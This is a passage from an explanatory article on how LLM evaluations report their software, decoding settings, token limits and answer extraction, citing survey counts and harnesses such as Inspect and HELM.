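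An evaluator can report the essentials in a sentence or two. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 93.18% on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems in one greedy run on vLLM 0.11.0, with thinking off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The limit truncated 0.2% of responses, and each response was graded on the number after the hash signs. The prompt and the individual responses can go in an appendix or a public file.

### What papers and evaluation programs record

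Published papers often don't say what software they used. Of the 9,018 papers in Pape and colleagues' survey, 6,761 (75%) linked to code or a project page. Among the GitHub repositories with usable code, 3,860 listed the software they needed and 1,778 didn't. Another 460 repositories were deleted, empty or contained only documentation, but 180 of the papers linking to them named the engine in the text, as did 820 of the 2,257 papers without a link.

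Altogether, at least 4,860 papers (54%) either named the engine or listed the required software. The true share may be higher, because this count leaves out links to other sites and papers with working code that named the engine only in their text. But a list of required software doesn't always give exact versions, so some of these papers may still not identify the engine that produced their scores.

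The survey didn't count how often papers report the extractor, decoding settings or token limit. Hochlehnert and colleagues' list of 21 reasoning models gives a rough idea of how often decoding settings and token limits are reported. It includes a temperature and a token limit for 20 of the models. It names no evaluation program for four models and lists only "custom" for another four. The token limits ranged from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of attempts per problem from 1 to 64.

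Evaluation harnesses can already produce some of the missing data. Chandrahas's software reads the score on each problem from the output of EleutherAI's harness and HELM, another widely used evaluation program. The Open LLM Leaderboard published output files of this kind, and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* used them to compare models on individual GSM8K problems. Inspect, a third program, has a built-in function for the standard error.

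A table of scores is enough for a paired comparison, but the checks that use fewer resources also require the raw response, the extracted answer and the reason the response ended. Before starting a long run, evaluators should confirm that the harness will save all three.
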